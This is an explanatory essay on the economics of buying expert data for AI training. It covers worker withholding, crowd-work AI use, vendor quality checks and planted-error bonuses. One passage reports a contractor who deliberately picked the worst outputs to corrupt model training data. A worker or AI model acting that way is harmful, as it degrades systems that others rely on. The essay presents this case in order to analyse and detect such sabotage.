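The model might also improve without the experts, or with less of their help, as in Scale AI's experiment with machine-written rubrics. Suppose a developer could build the adviser model without paid data, but a year later. If the $200,000 loss is spread evenly over five years, a decisive sale costs the seller one year's share, or $40,000, and selling pays at any q below 5%. The sales would also cause only $40 million of the profession's losses. The advisers would have less bargaining power if they acted together, because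 withholding their data would only delay the model by a year. But developers spend billions of dollars on experts' data, so they presumably expect it to be worth more than avoiding a short delay, at least in some fields.

### Little reason to spoil the data

An adviser would gain little by selling bad data to keep both the fee and a career. With q at 0.1%, adding hidden errors that made their contribution useless would protect $200 of future income on average. Honest work would pay better if there were more than a 4% chance that the vendor would notice and withhold the $5,000 fee. Convincing errors also take effort to write. If the vendor can easily replace a bad contribution, as it can replace a person who refuses, the benefit is close to zero.

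A contractor may still rush the work to save time, but a freelancer with thousands of possible replacements gains almost nothing by sabotaging the data to protect their profession. An employee who is the only person able to explain a company's billing system could gain much more, because q may be close to 1.

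## When workers hold back what they know

Factory workers hid how fast they could work long before their work could be used to train a model. Many earned piece rates, a fixed sum for each finished part. If the employer learned that a part took less time than expected, it could cut the rate, and the worker then had to produce more for the same pay. Employees whose recorded work trains a model have a similar reason to hold back, and they are often harder to replace than expert contractors.

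### Soldiering

American workers called deliberate slowness "soldiering". The engineer Frederick Taylor, famous for timing workers with a stopwatch, thought it almost universal in industry. His *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) distinguishes natural soldiering, which is simply taking it easy, from systematic soldiering, in which workers withhold what they know by working slowly on purpose to keep "their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done".

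In Taylor's explanation, employers decide in advance roughly what a certain kind of worker should earn in a day. They seldom know how fast a job can be done and rely on the shortest time on record. One quick day therefore proves to the employer that the job can be done faster, and everyone who does it afterwards has to work harder for the same money. Older workers taught younger ones to go slowly and put pressure on anyone who set a record. Laziness can't explain why some, according to Taylor, also held back their machines when producing much more would have taken no extra work.

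Taylor claimed that many men did only a third to a half of a proper day's work, though he was promoting his own system of management and may have exaggerated how much they held back. He also thought workers were wrong to fear that producing more would destroy jobs in their trade, since machines had made shoes so cheap that the industry employed more people than before. But he accepted that, under the usual pay systems, an individual worker had good reason to go slowly.

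The sociologist Donald Roy measured soldiering while working as a drill operator in an American machine shop for eleven months in 1944 and 1945. *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (Roy, 2000), the French translation of a 1952 paper, recounts his time there. He kept a diary and didn't tell the managers or the other workers that he was studying them. The shop guaranteed 85 cents an hour, and operators could earn more if they finished enough parts.

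Roy earned at least the guaranteed rate from piecework for 669 hours. In 74% of those hours he made between $1.25 and $1.34, and he made more than that for only an hour and a half. Jack Starkey, one of the best operators, had warned him about the limit before he started. Starkey said that if he turned in $1.50 worth of pump bodies an hour, the methods department would arrive the next day, retime the job and halve the price. He also told Roy about two men who had competed on the same machine until they reached $1.65 an hour and had their price cut in half. Starkey considered $1.29 safe and $1.30 too much.

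To find out what this limit cost him, Roy tested how fast he could go on 20 of the jobs. He could have averaged about $2.01 an hour instead of $1.25. By his estimate, 286 of the 786.5 hours he spent on these jobs were unnecessary, and he gave up about $600 in pay. The tests were short, but Roy thought he could have kept up most of those speeds with more practice. More experienced colleagues had even more time to spare. One said he did ten hours' work in four and then did nothing for the rest of the night shift.

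When a job paid too little for the operators to get near $1.25 an hour, they slowed down to save effort rather than to protect a price. They often worked at a pace worth 35 to 54 cents an hour and took the guaranteed 85 cents.

Roy's colleagues talked constantly about rate cuts, but he pointed out that this didn't prove they held back because they feared cuts. To test that, someone would have to remove the fear and see whether output rose. Elton Mayo, whose team had studied similar behaviour at Western Electric, believed workers limited output because they didn't understand management's economic reasoning. Roy could not rule this out, though the men he knew calculated their pay to the cent.

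### From a rate cut to a trained model

Cullen and colleagues use a mathematical model to study the same problem when the employer can train AI. The model has two periods, the present and the future. Each worker has a skill θ, which is the most they can contribute in one period. In the first period, the worker chooses how much of this skill to use where the employer can record it. This visible contribution, k, is also the worker's output.

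Hiding knowledge is a burden for the worker, who may have to keep conversations off company systems, leave steps out of documents or disguise what they ask an AI assistant. The burden is zero for a worker who reveals everything, and it stays the same or grows as they hide more.

Between the two periods, the employer uses the records to train an AI system of quality α(k), where k now covers all the workers' contributions. Each worker then bargains with the employer over pay again. The second period is the last, so the workers now use their full skill.

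Without AI, a worker and an employer who fail to agree in the second period both get nothing from the job. If they agree, they share the output θ, and the worker gets a fraction γ, so the wage is γθ. With AI, the employer can leave the job unfilled and still produce α(k). This is the employer's outside option, and only the output above it is left to share. The wage therefore falls to

γ × max(θ − α(k), 0)

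The second part means that the wage stops at zero once the system is as good as the worker.

The employer can't reward a worker for revealing more in the first period, because it doesn't know what the worker knows and can't write a contract that requires the worker to reveal it. A worker who reveals more avoids the cost of hiding knowledge but earns less later, so withholding is rational whenever the future pay it protects is worth more than that cost.

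Workers who don't realize that their records train the system will reveal everything and lose pay later. Many may be in this position. In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues asked US workers which material would be most useful for training a customer service model and a medical model. The right answer in both cases was examples from expert workers, and only 17% chose it for both.

### Two workers and one system

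Suppose two workers each have a skill of 10 (θ = 10) and get half of whatever there is to share (γ = 0.5). Each can choose a visible contribution from 4 to 10. The AI system learns from the larger contribution, and its quality is 0.6 times that contribution. Each unit of skill a worker hides reduces their payoff by 0.2. Both periods count equally, and first-period pay is fixed for now.

If both reveal everything, the system has a quality of 6. That leaves 4 to share, so each later earns 2. If both hide as much as they can, its quality is only 2.4, and each later earns 3.8. Subtracting the hiding cost of 1.2 leaves 2.6. The table shows what one of them gets in each case, counting only future pay and the cost of hiding:

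| | Colleague reveals all | Colleague hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker reveals all** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Worker hides** | 0.8 | 2.6 |

If one worker reveals everything, the other gains nothing by hiding, because the system learns from the first worker anyway. If one hides, the other does better by hiding too. Both revealing everything and both hiding are therefore equilibria, meaning neither worker can do better by changing strategy alone. The same is true if both choose the same level of disclosure in between.

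Cullen and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They assume that workers' contributions are substitutes, so each one improves the system less when others have already contributed a lot. Workers then have more reason to reveal what they know when their colleagues have done so, since one more disclosure does little further damage and hiding knowledge still takes effort.

Under piece rates, too, one fast worker revealed what everybody could do, which explains why Starkey took such an interest in a newcomer's output. In an office where 20 people do the same job, one cooperative colleague can make it pointless for the others to hold back what they know, and they may not know who that colleague is.

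Whether a worker hides knowledge also depends on how much they care about the future. In the example, a worker who gives the second period less than two thirds as much weight as the first should reveal everything, even if the colleague hides. Someone who plans to leave next month therefore has little reason to hide what they know.

### How the employer can lose too

An employer that expects the workers to hide what they know will pay them less from the start, so hiding is less attractive than it has looked so far, even if both do it. If both hide, each produces only 4 in the first period and bears a hiding cost of 1.2, which leaves 2.8 to share with the employer. Under the bargaining rule that Cullen and colleagues use, each worker gets half of this plus the hiding cost, so first-period pay drops from 5 to 2.6.

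| | First-period pay | Hiding cost | Later pay | Total for each worker | Total for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| **AI, both reveal** | 5.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 26.0 |
| **AI, both hide** | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 15.2 |

The AI system never does any work in this example. Its quality is at most 6, and a worker produces 10, so the employer always prefers to hire the worker. The system's only effect is to give the employer a better alternative when bargaining with the workers. If the workers reveal everything, the employer gains 6 and the two workers lose 3 each.

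If both workers hide what they know, the employer loses 12 units of output in the first period and gets a weaker system. The employer ends up with 15.2, less than the 20 it would have had without AI. The workers are also worse off than without AI, and even worse off than if both had revealed everything. But once the employer has set first-period pay expecting both to hide, neither worker can gain by being the only one to reveal.

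Cullen and colleagues identify three conditions that together make everyone lose: workers can freely hide everything they know, every contribution would improve the system, and the system can't outperform any worker. Workers then contribute nothing in the first period, so the employer gets no output and no useful system, and nobody earns anything until the second period.

An employer in this situation would gain by promising not to train on its workers' records, if the workers believed the promise. But once it has the records, it can lower wages by breaking the promise. Cullen and colleagues also examine what happens if workers own the data, which changes workers' reasons to hide what they know.

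One of the assumptions that matter is that workers' contributions are substitutes, which isn't always true. Suppose one employee knows how a company codes its invoices, another knows who approves the exceptions, and a system needs both to be useful. If the first explains the coding, the second employee's knowledge is all the system still lacks, so the second has more reason to withhold it.

Workers in the model also can't leave for another job. A programmer with a good offer from another company has less to lose from a strong system at their current one. First-period pay in the model doesn't depend on what any one worker reveals, but real employers often promote people who write good documentation and help their colleagues. An employee who wants a promotion might share more than the model predicts, at least until they get it.

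### What workers say they would do

To test whether workers would react this way, Cullen and colleagues included an experiment in the Prolific survey described earlier, from their 2025 draft. They randomly assigned each of the 1,039 workers to watch one of two short videos. Both showed AI handling customer calls, expense reports and presentations, but only one explained that such systems can learn from records of people doing the same work.

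The researchers then asked how willing participants were to share their skills with their employer in up to five ways: recording a demonstration, writing detailed documentation, accepting more monitoring, handing over work-related private messages and handing over prompts from personal AI accounts. They averaged the refusals into a withholding index. The index was 35% higher (in relative terms, not percentage points) among those who had learned where the training data comes from. Only one of the five differences was statistically significant on its own at the usual 5% level.

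The researchers also asked participants to imagine that their employer was monitoring them and to say whether they would work more slowly, do worse work or avoid the monitored systems. They called these behaviors sandbagging. Their index of sandbagging was 19% higher in the informed group, but the difference was small enough to have arisen by chance.

The participants' answers had no consequences for them. A worker can tell a researcher that they would refuse to document their job and then do it when their manager asks. The questions also came minutes after a video about how employers could copy people's skills, so some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. The effect could be weaker a month later, or stronger in a company that has just announced layoffs.

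Cullen and colleagues report in a 2026 summary that workers believe they have substantial flexibility in how much of their knowledge they share with their employer.

### Choices with something at stake

Many of the participants earn part of their income from surveys, and companies are developing AI systems that answer surveys in people's place. This let Cullen and colleagues ask about a job that participants were doing at that moment. In the 2025 draft, they asked participants for permission to use their answers to develop such a system. Nearly everyone agreed. The informed group was about 3% less likely to agree, but the difference was only marginally significant.

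The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid for a 100-minute survey to help build an AI model of their own preferences. Informed participants asked for $13 (about 25%) more than the others. When the researchers added that they might use someone else's data if the price was too high, the gap shrank to $4 (about 10%). The $13 difference was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the contrast between employees and contractors, since people asked for less extra money when they were told they could be replaced.

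A later version of the experiment found a much larger effect. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes the March 2026 version, which had 971 participants. The video now explained that AI could learn from participants' own survey responses, and the researchers offered them a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey data. In the informed group, 41% turned down the bonus, compared with 25% of the others. Informed participants were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing wage.

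These refusals are better evidence than a statement of intent, because people gave up money. The article presents them as support for the theory that workers protect their future bargaining power. But a developer can easily replace one survey taker, so refusing protects almost none of that person's future income. Many of those who refused probably had other reasons, such as privacy or a feeling that the deal was unfair. A quarter of participants refused even without the explanation, which suggests such reasons are common.

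It is also unclear how well the result applies to employees. An employee may have far more to protect than a survey taker, but refusing an employer is riskier than turning down a researcher's bonus.

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to ordinary office work in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*. In June and July 2026, they had 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing complete a simulated task from their own field. A human resources specialist, for example, had to respond to an employee who complained privately about a manager and didn't want the complaint filed. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then discussed the case with two simulated coworkers. A language model turned their written answers and discussions into a draft "skill", a set of reusable instructions, which participants could correct.

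The researchers then asked participants for permission to put the material into an organization's library. They told half of them that other professionals would use it and the other half that AI systems would. Thirty of 31 people agreed to share with professionals (97%), but only 23 of 30 agreed to share with AI (77%). The tasks were the same in both groups, so the difference can't come from a general reluctance to share work.

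The difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test if one more participant had agreed to share with AI. The organization was imaginary, but the results were broadly similar when participants made a second decision about a real skill library.

Five people in the AI group mentioned the risk of being replaced, compared with one in the other group. Participants also expected to lose more influence by sharing with AI (4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.1). Both groups worried that others would use their advice out of context. People in the AI group more often wanted to keep control after sharing, for instance by being notified when someone used their material or by withdrawing permission later.

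More than three quarters of the AI group still agreed, but they had already done the work for $10, and no real employer was involved. Song and colleagues point out that people may share more readily in a paid study than at work. Those who refused did so openly, after giving full answers, so the study measures whether people give permission, not whether they would leave things out if they knew from the start that a model would learn from them.

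### False and incomplete records

Roy saw operators in his shop falsify their production records by keeping a private stock of finished parts and turning them in on a later day. One night in March 1945, Roy made 89 parts and handed in 129, including 40 he had saved. The company's figures therefore showed how much operators chose to report each day, not how much they had made. On the 20 jobs he tested, the recorded hours were about 57% more than he would have needed at full speed. A system trained on the company's figures would have learned the false pace that operators reported.

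There is little comparable evidence from offices that train AI. Song and colleagues mention a backlash at Meta over its plan to collect employees' activity for training, but employees who object openly aren't necessarily feeding the system false information. In the researchers' own experiment, participants could change or delete what the language model had extracted from their answers, and they generally made few changes. They had no job to protect in the study, so their behavior is weak evidence of what an anxious employee would do.

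Workers probably leave things out more often than they insert errors. Colleagues rely on the same documents, so a false step in a procedure can cause trouble the next day and be traced to its author. An omission is harder to notice and easy to excuse, since a busy employee may not have had time to write down how they handle an awkward client. A manager with only the document to go on couldn't tell whether the employee was protecting a job, saving time or unable to put the knowledge into words.

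New software makes refusing to explain a less effective way for workers to withhold knowledge. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that builds a skill from records of a person's work. These records, which a user supplies, can include emails, documents, screenshots and chat logs from services such as Slack, DingTalk and WeChat. The tool produces one file on how the person works, such as what they check first when reviewing code, and another on how they communicate. Users can improve the result with comments such as "she would push back here".

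The tool was designed for teams that lose a colleague, and it works from the colleague's records without their help. Someone who wanted to keep their knowledge out of such a skill would have to hold back in ordinary messages for months or years. In terms of the two-period model, this makes hiding knowledge more harmful to the worker, who also needs those messages to do their own work. Moving sensitive conversations to phone calls would be easier, but colleagues could no longer search for what they had agreed.

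By 28 May 2026, the project had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark or endorse software. Its public gallery listed 215 skills, which can also imitate celebrities or people from a user's private life. Zhou and colleagues treat these numbers as a sign of how widely the project has spread, not of how well the skills work. The numbers don't show how many employers have used it to copy staff, or whether those staff now write their messages differently.

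### Paying for knowledge in instalments

If workers hold back because sharing what they know will cost them future income, an employer could pay them for the loss. But whoever goes first has to trust the other, because a worker who is paid up front can take the money and explain very little, while an employer who has already heard everything has no further reason to pay.

In *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers*, Kuang, Liu and Wei (2025) use a mathematical model to work out how an employer and an expert could deal with each other when neither trusts the other and no court can enforce their agreement. The employer wants the expert to train a novice, who is a person, not an AI system, but the conflict is similar. As the novice learns more, the employer earns more and the expert earns less. The employer sees how much the expert has taught only one period later.

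The arrangement that earns the employer the most goes in steps:

1. In the first period, the expert teaches as much as the arrangement can support, with no payment in advance.
2. In the next period, the employer checks what the novice has learned and immediately pays the expert for all the future income that this teaching will cost.
3. The expert then teaches a further portion, which is worth exactly as much to the employer as the payment it has just made.
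4. The two repeat the second and third steps, usually with no final date.

The expert stops teaching if the employer fails to pay, and the employer stops paying if the expert teaches too little. The employer keeps paying because there is always something left to learn, so the expert can't teach everything at once.

Suppose passing on all of an expert's knowledge would cost the expert $9,000 a year and raise the employer's profit by $20,000 a year, with both amounts proportional to the share taught. Each side values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Under the rules Kuang and colleagues derive, the expert teaches half of the knowledge in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on.

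Sharing the first half of the knowledge costs the expert $4,500 a year from then on. That permanent loss is worth $45,000 at the time of payment, so the employer pays that amount in the second year. The employer is willing to pay because the next quarter of the knowledge will bring it $5,000 a year from the following year, which is also worth $45,000. In the third year the employer pays $22,500, and the payments continue to halve each year.

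The payments cover only what the expert loses by teaching, which is just enough to remove the reason for holding back. The expert ends up exactly as well off as if they had taught nothing, and the employer keeps all of the gain. An expert with more bargaining power might get a better deal.

In other cases, the expert never teaches everything. If the two sides care only moderately about the future, the employer can't credibly promise payments large enough to get the last part of the knowledge. If they care very little about the future, the expert teaches nothing. The more patient they are, the faster the expert teaches, though never all at once.

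Kuang and colleagues compare their result with General Motors' joint venture with the Chinese carmaker SAIC, which began in 1997. GM passed on technology over many years, while the local government gave it cheap land, tax breaks and preferential treatment in public purchasing. SAIC launched its own brand in 2006, but in 2012 GM was still withholding some of its most valuable technology. The case fits the theory but can't test it, since GM may have had other reasons to move slowly.

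Unlike a novice, an AI system can be copied many times, so the company's gain may be much larger than one expert's loss. If the gain in the example were $200,000 a year instead of $20,000, the expert would teach 95% of the knowledge in the first year, because the remaining 5% would be valuable enough to keep the employer paying. The total compensation would still cover only the expert's loss.

The arrangement also requires the expert to control how quickly they share what they know. That is realistic for someone who explains a billing system in a series of interviews, but less so for someone whose screen the employer already records. The employer must also be able to judge how much it has received. It could test a model on past cases, but might miss the rare exceptions that the expert has kept back. And if a colleague knows the same things, the employer can go to the colleague instead of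 paying the expert in full.

Retirement removes much of the problem. In an extension of the model where experts retire and novices replace them, an expert teaches everything by the end of their career, because a well-trained successor can't reduce their income after they leave. Aldo Cimino, Campbell Soup's cooker specialist, was near retirement when engineers interviewed him. A 35-year-old specialist would have had 30 years of income to protect, and Campbell might have had to pay far more for the same answers.

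## Low effort, machine-written answers and paying for quality

Many contractors on vendor platforms have a financial reason to rush, though few have one to spoil data. Suppose a task pays a flat $30 and takes an hour to do properly. Someone who finishes it in 15 minutes with a chatbot's help earns $120 an hour, and still earns $60 an hour if the vendor rejects half of the rushed tasks.

Paying by the hour removes this temptation, but vendors that do so usually set time limits. In a Communications Workers of America survey of US data workers, more than half of those who get a time estimate for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Katya accepted a second Mercor project because she had just lost her first without warning, 科技迷M reports. The introductory video call was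 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep. Workers who fear removal can become more careful, but they can also end up guessing at an unclear instruction to avoid losing time by asking.

Many of these tasks are also easy to hand to a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than ten thousand workers. One said "tons" of people had been caught using AI. Another, who lost the job over doubts about the "authenticity" of their work, told Cox they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. Mercor says its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

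### Carelessness, withholding and sabotage

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes spoiled data on purpose. When rating outputs, this person either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one. With two outputs, random choices match a careful rater's about half the time, while deliberately bad choices match much less often. A vendor that noticed a rater consistently making bad choices could reverse them and recover some useful information.

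The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That fits the earlier calculation that sabotage does almost nothing to protect a replaceable seller's income. But this person was motivated by guilt about the work and a desire to harm the models, not by income. One anonymous interview can't show how common this is.

Deliberately withheld knowledge is harder to recognize than low effort or machine-written answers. A hurried expert may leave out the same rare exception as one protecting their job, so the motive is seldom clear from a single piece of work.

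A vendor could better distinguish low effort from withholding by changing the conditions for some contractors, chosen at random. If they include more exceptions when they get more time or a bonus for thoroughness, the omissions were probably due to low effort. If extra time changes nothing, but they leave out more when they learn that the model will do their own job, withholding is more likely.

### How much crowd work do machines write?

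The best measurements of machine-written answers come from crowd platforms, where people do short online tasks for researchers and companies. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

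*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found a similar rate on Prolific, a platform popular with academics. This follow-up estimated that models had written about a third of 168 summaries collected in July 2023. Later that month, the researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to different instructions and obstacles to using AI. The estimated rate was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when the instructions asked people not to use AI and the abstract appeared as an image, which made it harder to copy. Of 31 workers whose timing or pasted text showed they had used AI, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

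The machine-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones (40% compared with 31%), so a buyer who only wanted good summaries might have preferred them. But they were also much more similar to one another, which matters to a buyer paying for many people's separate judgements.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, and these made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of that work may have come from organized groups with many accounts.

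The estimates of AI use on Prolific, a third and later 8%, are not enough to conclude that it fell, because the two studies measured different things. People also have less reason to use a chatbot to answer a survey than to summarize a medical paper. In the 2023 experiment, the text classifier estimated that 27.6% of unrestricted workers used AI, while a stricter method based on timing and pasted text flagged only 10.9%.

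Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen machine-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. Some who saw none may have missed them. Nine of the 155 people who took the full survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

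None of these studies measured expert contractors, who earn more per task, go through more screening and have more to lose if a vendor removes them. They also get longer writing tasks, where a chatbot saves more time. A developer therefore can't tell from the crowd figures what share of its rubrics a machine wrote.

### Failures at vendors and in expert-written tests

The best-known failure at a vendor involved Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was supposed to have specialists train Google's models. According to Futurism, internal documents obtained by Inc. described contributors flooding the programme with "spam" for 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information, and reasoning written by ChatGPT-style models. In a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it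 had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a vendor can receive a lot of spam and filter most of it out. Scale did try to track its unreliable workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets in which Scale labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". The documents show that spam reached Scale, but they don't show how much of it reached Google.

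Experts who aren't cheating also make mistakes, and outsiders can count those mistakes in public tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, mostly written by academics. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had official answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's organizers later found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar subset.

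Part of the cause was probably the organizers' rule of accepting only questions that leading models got wrong. A model's answer is also marked wrong when the official answer is mistaken. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and all five pass this filter. If models fail one in ten of the 95 sound questions, about ten of those pass too. A third of the accepted questions would then have wrong answers, even though the experts were right 95% of the time. Vendors that pay for questions that stump models face the same problem, so they need a second expert to check each answer.

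### What each check catches

Vendors start by screening credentials. Mercor's AI interviewer asks applicants about details in their résumés, and successful applicants then go through a background check. This keeps out people who don't know the subject, but it can't show how carefully someone will work on their fortieth task, and it doesn't stop qualified workers from withholding what they know.

Vendors test people while they work by mixing in gold questions, which are tasks whose answers the vendor already knows, and removing anyone who gets too many wrong. With ten gold questions that each offer two choices, someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. But someone who pastes answers from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time has a 91% chance, so passing is now much weaker evidence that a person did the work.

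Such checks still catch some people who use AI. In the drone survey, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of the others. The chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all passed it, so the researchers suspect that these participants used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. A skilled person who holds back can easily pass gold questions, because the vendor can only ask about things it already knows.

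Buyers can also give the same task to several people. If three people each label an image correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain disappears if all three ask the same chatbot, because they will make the same mistakes. A majority can also outvote the one specialist who noticed a rare exception. If several experts leave out the same thing, comparing their answers won't reveal the omission.

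In peer review, a second expert reads the work and can catch errors that no gold question covers. Reviewers also check for machine-written text by looking for repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Cox quotes an internal document from the OpenAI projects that tells reviewers not to use detection software, which it calls unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". In Xu and Malkin's study, two human raters missed 11 of the people whom other evidence had flagged, and suspected six others whom that evidence had not flagged.

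Even a fairly good reviewer can accuse many innocent people. Suppose 80 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and the reviewer suspects 80% of them and 5% of the rest. That makes 64 correct suspicions and 46 false ones. The OpenAI document also tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone, so that others can't learn what to hide, but this makes it harder for an innocent contractor to answer the charge.

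Review is somewhat better than the other checks at catching workers who withhold knowledge, since a reviewer from the same profession may notice that a familiar exception is missing. It won't help if only the author knows the exception, as when only one employee understands a billing system. A reviewer paid per item also has the same reason to rush as the author.

Some vendors install software that records what happens on the contractor's computer. Katya had to accept such software before she could start at Mercor. In the drone survey, the useful sign of AI use was copying the question and then pasting in text from somewhere else. Switching between browser tabs was a poor sign, and AI users clicked the mouse about as often as everyone else. Speed didn't help either, since suspected AI users typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference could be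 chance. Yet in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 64% of the researchers who had seen machine-written answers counted unusual speed as a warning sign.

Blocking copy and paste had mixed results when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% of participants still used AI, by their estimate, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Recording software can't detect what an expert knew and deliberately left out, even when it confirms that a person typed every word.

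### Paying people to agree

A buyer that doesn't know the right answer can pay workers when they agree with one another. Workers can easily defeat the simplest version by all giving the same answer to every task. To correct for this, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013 to measure how often two workers' answers match on the same task, minus how often they match on different tasks.

Suppose half of all answers are good, and two careful workers each judge them correctly 90% of the time. They agree on the same task 82% of the time, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. Their judgements of two different tasks match 50% of the time by chance, and their score is the difference, 0.32. Two workers who always say "good" match 100% of the time on both the same task and different tasks, so they score zero.

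But if both workers copy the same chatbot, they agree on every shared task. If the chatbot calls half of the answers good, their score is 0.50, well above that of the careful pair. The formula rewards answers that vary with the task in the same way for both workers, whether their shared source is the truth or a chatbot. It also gives an expert no reason to reveal something only they know, because nobody else's answer will match it.

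### Why better models make checking expensive

Contractors often review a model's output instead of starting from nothing. If the model is nearly always right, a reviewer can approve everything without reading it and will rarely be wrong.

Suppose the model makes an error in a share e of its outputs, and checking one output costs the reviewer c in time and effort. The reviewer gets a bonus b for each error they catch. If checking always finds the error, it earns the reviewer e × b on average, so checking is worthwhile only if

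b ≥ c/e

If checking costs $2, the bonus must be at least $20 when 10% of outputs contain an error and $200 when 1% do.

The buyer pays a $200 bonus only once per hundred items on average, so the cost is still $2 an item. But the reviewer's income becomes very uneven. Someone who checks 50 items a day would earn no bonus on about six days in ten. The buyer also has to confirm that each reported error is real.

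Paying for correct answers is much more expensive. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, and checking raises this by only one percentage point. So the reward for a correct answer must still be $200 to justify $2 of effort, but the buyer now pays it for almost every item.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their research, a company might rationally delay using a better AI system, do without human review, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps reviewers alert. An AI that failed in predictable places would help, because people could check only those places.

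Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem affects every payment rule based only on whether submitted answers are correct, not just simple bonuses. This includes ordinary gold questions and agreement between workers. To keep reviewers making any given level of effort, the expected payment must grow without limit as the model's error rate, e, approaches zero. With a fixed reward per correct answer, it grows in proportion to 1/e, so it rises tenfold when errors fall from 10% to 1%. For more complicated rules, Yin and colleagues prove only that it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/e, which doubles over the same range.

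Their solution is to plant errors. If the buyer adds errors to a further share s of the items and pays for every error caught, the minimum bonus falls to

c/(e + s)

With a 1% natural error rate and 5% planted errors, a $2 check requires a bonus of about $33. The bonus never has to exceed $40, however good the model becomes.

Yin and colleagues pay the bonus only for planted errors, so in this example it would be $40 (c/s) whatever the model's accuracy. The buyer would never have to investigate a claimed error, because it knows where it planted them. The average bonus is again $2 an item. The buyer also has to pay for making the planted errors, and reviewers spend 5% of their time on items that produce no new data.

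The reviewer must not be able to spot a planted error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest altering some of the model's outputs or reusing real mistakes that people corrected earlier. Real mistakes look more natural, but a buyer may not have enough of them.

In the simulations, combining planted errors with careful selection of items for human labelling cut the cost of an equally precise estimate by about 80% on opinion survey data and about 70% on protein data. The reviewers were also simulated, and they adjusted their effort exactly as the formula predicts. Tired people might not, so the savings with real contractors could be smaller.

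Expert contractors who write stumpers are partly protected from incentive collapse, because models often get these tasks wrong and a contractor who pastes in a model's answer is likely to fail review. This protection will weaken if models improve faster than vendors can find new weaknesses. Planted errors don't reveal whether an expert is withholding knowledge, because an expert can catch every planted error and still not mention things the buyer doesn't know to ask about.

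### Paying for evidence

A buyer may get more from an expert by paying for proof instead of opinions. In *Brave New Data*, Zou (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how to do this. One motivating example is OpenAI's review of SWE-bench, described earlier.

In a simple case, a buyer must decide whether to include a task in a test. The expert has a private opinion about whether the task is sound or flawed. They tell the buyer what they think, then choose whether to look for evidence that it is sound or evidence that it is flawed, and how hard to look. Any evidence they find is conclusive. They can find evidence only for what is true, and more effort makes finding it more likely. They can hide evidence but can't invent it. The buyer sees only the stated opinion and any evidence the expert shares, and wants to avoid a wrong decision without paying too much.

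The buyer does best by paying the expert only for evidence, and nothing for an opinion. Whether the buyer should pay for both kinds of evidence or only one depends on how much effort it takes to investigate.

If proof that a task is sound earns the same reward as proof that it is flawed, experts look for proof of what they already believe. Someone who is 80% sure that a task is sound tries to prove it sound, since that is the more likely way to get paid. This works well when investigating takes little effort. A modest reward is then enough to make the expert search thoroughly, and if a thorough search finds no proof that the task is sound, the task is probably flawed.

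When investigation takes a lot of work, the same reward buys a less thorough search, and the buyer learns little when it finds nothing. Much of the money then goes to experts for confirming what they had already said for free. The buyer does better to reward only one kind of evidence, such as proof of a flaw. An expert who thinks the task is sound can then earn the reward only by finding a flaw, which is the less likely result. They will seldom find one, but when they do, it changes the buyer's decision.

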